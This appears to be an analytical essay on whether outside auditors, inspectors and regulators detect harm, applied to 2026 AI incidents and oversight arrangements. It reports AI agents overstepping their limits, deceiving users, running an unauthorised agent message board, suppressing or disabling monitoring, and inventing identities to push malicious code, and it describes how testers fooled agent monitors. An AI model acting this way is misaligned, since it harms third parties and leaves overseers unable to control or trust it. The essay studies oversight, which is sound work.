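Hospitals investigated few of the cases they captured and made improvements after even fewer. *Hospital ‘harm events’ slip through the cracks, HHS OIG finds* (Early, 2025) reports that federal or state rules required hospitals to disclose only 16% of the cases they had captured. If hospitals captured 51% of all cases and disclosed everything the rules required, the authorities would have heard about only around 8% of all cases.

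The Inspector General's reviewers had much better recall, but their follow-up appeared almost seven years after the month it examined, far too late to help the patients. It can still show hospitals and regulators where the gaps are, though the response so far has been limited. HHS OIG's tracker lists none of the report's recommendations as implemented, and OIG closed one of them in November 2025.

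The rate of patient harm has hardly changed. The Inspector General's first national study, in 2010, found that more than one in four hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the 2022 study that supplied the cases for the follow-up, found a rate of 25% for October 2018, and reviewers judged 43% of the harm preventable. Patients may have been sicker in the later study, which could hide some progress. Still, hospitals seem to have become better at recording harm but not much better at preventing it.

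### Inspections chosen at random

It is hard to measure whether outside inspections prevent harm, because regulators tend to visit after something has gone wrong. Comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless, because the inspected ones were more dangerous to begin with. Comparing injuries before and after a visit can make inspections look too effective, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes.

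California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries, which let researchers avoid this problem. In a 2012 study in Science, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not.

Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of companies' own logs, which can show more injuries after an inspection because the company keeps better records.

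This is the best evidence here that outside oversight reduces harm. Companies in both groups had already set up whatever internal safety arrangements they wanted. The study doesn't establish how inspections reduced harm. Inspectors may have found hazards that managers had missed, or the threat of a fine may have made managers fix hazards they already knew about.

The result is also about common injuries, not rare disasters. If each workplace had a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion per year, 409 of them would have about two explosions in five years, too few for a study of that size to detect a 9.4% reduction. Anyone who wanted similar evidence about AI would probably have to measure something frequent, such as unauthorised network access during training runs, and assume it is related to worse incidents.

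### Detecting a precursor and reducing harm

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits of AI companies partly because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. The 737 MAX and Responsible Care's record on pollution support this. But the FAA and OSHA also missed serious dangers, the FAA because it had delegated the work and OSHA because it looked at the wrong figures. Being outside the company did not help them much without the right information.

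Few of these studies measure both detection and harm. The hospital studies measure detection well but were not designed to test whether better detection would have protected patients, and the California study measures harm but not detection. An exception is the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, which recorded both how truthfully auditors reported and how much the plants polluted afterwards.

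| Setting | What insiders caught or missed | What outsiders caught or missed | What happened to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Representatives questioned the single sensor and repeated activation; colleagues discounted their concerns | The FAA missed the fault before certification, then estimated its danger after the first crash | A second crash killed 157 people |
| Confidential reporting in aviation | Pilots and others send in about 100,000 reports a year | NASA collects and shares the reports but cannot order changes | No controlled estimate |
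| Texas City refinery | Workers feared a disaster; managers relied on injury rates | OSHA also used injury rates to choose many inspections | The explosion killed 15 people |
| Responsible Care | Members checked themselves | Nobody outside had to verify compliance in the early years | Pollution fell more slowly among members; one study found fewer accidents |
| Hospitals | Captured about 14% of harm in the 2012 study and 51% in the 2025 study | HHS OIG's reviewers found the missed cases, but years later | Stayed at about one patient in four |
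| California workplaces | Not measured | Not measured | Random inspections cut injuries by 9.4% |

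## Do outside bodies catch what AI companies miss?

Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Relying on victims is a poor way to detect a problem, because a victim can't see the agents until they reach its own systems and may miss them even then. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July about its models' break-ins hadn't noticed them. Outside researchers exposed the agents' posts on the German software wiki, but OpenAI already knew about the posts, so the researchers did more to inform the public than to detect the problem.

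No public account describes a regulator noticing a precursor to any of these incidents. So far, the outsiders best placed to find precursors have been *external assessors*, organisations that examine a company's models or practices but have no legal powers.

### METR's survey of four companies

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

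METR examined whether agents could do this, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, especially when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement.

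METR collected 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from public reports, private disclosures by AI companies and METR's own tests. METR scored each one on how far the agent had overstepped its task and how much it had tried to conceal. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

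According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Less than two months later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were cooperating on an unauthorised message board. The report was right about the kind of danger. Its reassurance was also right, because the agents lasted for days only while nobody was actively investigating them. But its warning was too general for OpenAI to know which run to stop. The report mostly covered February and March, before agents began leaving each other notes in the package service.

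METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it updates as it finds new cases, lists 44 incidents. AI companies supplied some of them, so the total does not measure what METR can detect. Twenty-five combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". OpenAI did not apply such monitoring in its July evaluations.

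### Attempts to defeat the monitors

For the same report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A real model usually has to write out its reasoning to do something this difficult, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

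METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as reported in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

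These two exercises uncovered precursors in the controls and are the clearest evidence that outsiders can find what a company has missed. Two tests can't establish how common such faults are. But if only one in ten monitoring systems had a serious gap, tests of two unrelated systems would both find one only about 1% of the time.

It is less clear that the testers succeeded because they were outsiders. A company's own staff could do the same work if they had the time and were told to break the monitor. The OpenAI testers also depended on insiders for code and explanations. Outsiders probably helped because they brought different assumptions and weren't responsible for building the system.

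The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier work, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public accounts do not show whether those agents used a flaw the testers had already found.

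### An outside tester's own incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but it acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on somebody being careful.

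Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as roughly 7%. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking safeguards, so the figures do not describe how these models behave for ordinary users.

AISI made several of the mistakes that the companies had made. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and nobody was monitoring them as they worked. An error in the instructions also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and conceded that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. This resembles the false assurance from past success that Vaughan described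 at NASA.

The lapse is harder to excuse because the behaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic had already started searching its own evaluations by then. AISI had no product to release and no obvious financial reason to ignore the danger, so its independence from the AI companies evidently did not prevent this mistake.

AISI responded to the incident much better than it had guarded against it. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs, told the people and organisations affected, and published an account that describes their own errors. AISI also plans an outside review by METR.

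The tests still produced useful public evidence about Mythos 5, although a few days earlier Anthropic had itself found a case of the model breaking into real systems. AISI may not always be able to run such tests. It receives advanced models under voluntary agreements, Shepparton News reported, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's study of the Hugging Face intrusion is a good test of what a company will let outsiders see after a serious incident. METR had recently described what a full investigation would require, so we can compare that with the access it received.

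| What METR proposed | What METR and Redwood got |
|---|---|
| Freedom to run all the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing on how the behaviour arose, which was outside the agreed scope |
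| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which included the 27 June alert and the early July outage. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, so it could study why agents joined the attack, but not why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. It also did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI itself had added one of the seven agreed questions, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

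The team was also very small for the job. If all three people had spent eight hours a day for six days just reading 1,300 transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, and many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to do the reading, although Sol was one of the models under investigation.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which it used for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

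METR argues that accepting these terms produced much more evidence than the public would otherwise have had. OpenAI originally offered two days and about 285 transcripts. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited it back twice and supplied almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. METR also worried that a hostile report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, which is a serious concern as long as companies can refuse access.

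It is also the main reason to doubt the work's independence. METR disclosed that it had thought about this effect while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, and that the effect had influenced some judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. This unusually candid disclosure confirms critics' suspicion that an assessor can feel pressure even when it takes no fee. METR could lose access to the next incident by reporting honestly, much as the auditors in Gujarat could lose a client.

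### The case for an accident investigator

Some critics want AI incidents investigated the way air accidents are. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents. It decides what to examine, can demand records and testimony, and publishes its findings without the manufacturer's permission. Manufacturers lend it technical staff but do not write its conclusions.

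An AI investigator with these powers could have asked who approved the restart on 7 July and what evidence they had seen. It could also have compared OpenAI's chronology with the company's tickets and messages. METR had no authority to do either.

The drawback is that outside investigations can be slow. Major air accident investigations often take a year or more, during which an AI company might release three new models. METR published its findings 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It has suggested quick, narrow investigations to establish the basic facts, followed by fuller ones. That seems sensible, and it would work better if an agency could require the fuller investigations.

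Even a powerful investigator would start work only after an incident, so it could reduce the chance of later incidents but not the first. It would also need staff who understand how companies train models, and many such people already work for AI companies or the few organisations that assess those companies.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The paper is right about the timing, but Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to do embedded evaluation itself.

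In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it with "employee-like access". Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

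By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give a six-person team from METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

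OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers during training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
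| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |

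If the work started when OpenAI announced it, Transluce's pilot would end in late December 2026 and Apollo's in March 2027. It was therefore too early in December 2026 to judge the programme by its findings.

The access is narrower than Altman's pledge implied. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

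These limits matter because some of the 2026 warnings were known mainly to staff. An OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in May, and an assessor who could talk freely with engineers or search their messages might have heard about it. An assessor who could speak only to people on a list would have had to know whom to ask. Employees already nervous after the October dismissals may also be reluctant to approach an assessor if OpenAI will find out.

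Outside bodies are also limited by which models they examine. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest training run, while the July intrusion began in an evaluation of a research prototype. Apollo has a broader remit, but OpenAI selects which models Apollo can examine in the first stage, and it might not include a prototype that few people use.

Apollo negotiated better publication terms than METR and Redwood had for their summer test of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

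Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI describing the work as support for its commitments under the accord. The programme may be a retreat from the pledge or just a cautious first phase, and the next set of access terms should make it clearer which.

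Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may still find important faults, but its work is a weaker check on OpenAI than an assessment meant mainly for the public.

The industry also relies heavily on METR. METR surveyed four companies, tested the monitors at two of them, studied the Hugging Face intrusion, and now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI also plans to use it. METR's experience at one company probably helps it at the next, but anything its methods tend to miss could go unnoticed at every company it assesses. Having several assessors at OpenAI reduces that risk somewhat.

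Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the published terms gives an assessor the authority to order a halt. An embedded assessor is unlikely to be faster than OpenAI's own responders, and would still have to persuade someone at the company to act. Assessors are therefore better suited to checking whether monitors cover the right systems than to handling live alerts.

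### What the law requires

Governments can compel companies to provide information that an invited assessor might never receive, but so far the main laws on advanced AI focus on companies' own reports.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reporting duties in August 2025; enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 | Without undue delay; the code of practice allows five days for a serious cyberattack | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
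| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European Commission has the strongest powers to investigate AI companies directly. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It is less clear how far they apply to a research prototype that a company never puts on the market.

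The reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to help detection. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the agents took the first confidential data. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, within every deadline in the table. For Anthropic's January break-in, the deadlines would not have started until August, when the company found it.

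Definitions can also leave out serious cases. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face intrusion caused neither. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the intrusion met each of these conditions.

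These rules mostly don't cover ordinary precursors, such as an evaluation that nobody monitors. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report many safety system failures even when no harm follows. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries can include only risks that the company has already recognised.

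### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older and broader laws against OpenAI. His office sent the company an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

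Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about what METR's computing cost. A court could count violations very differently, for example by counting misleading public statements. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

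According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted 80-odd losses of control to Bonta's office, about three times as many as it had made public. It isn't clear whether OpenAI volunteered that figure or gave it in response to the subpoena. Either way, OpenAI had found and counted these cases itself. If it had noticed only half of all the losses of control, it would have left out about 80 more even if it told the state about every case it knew of.
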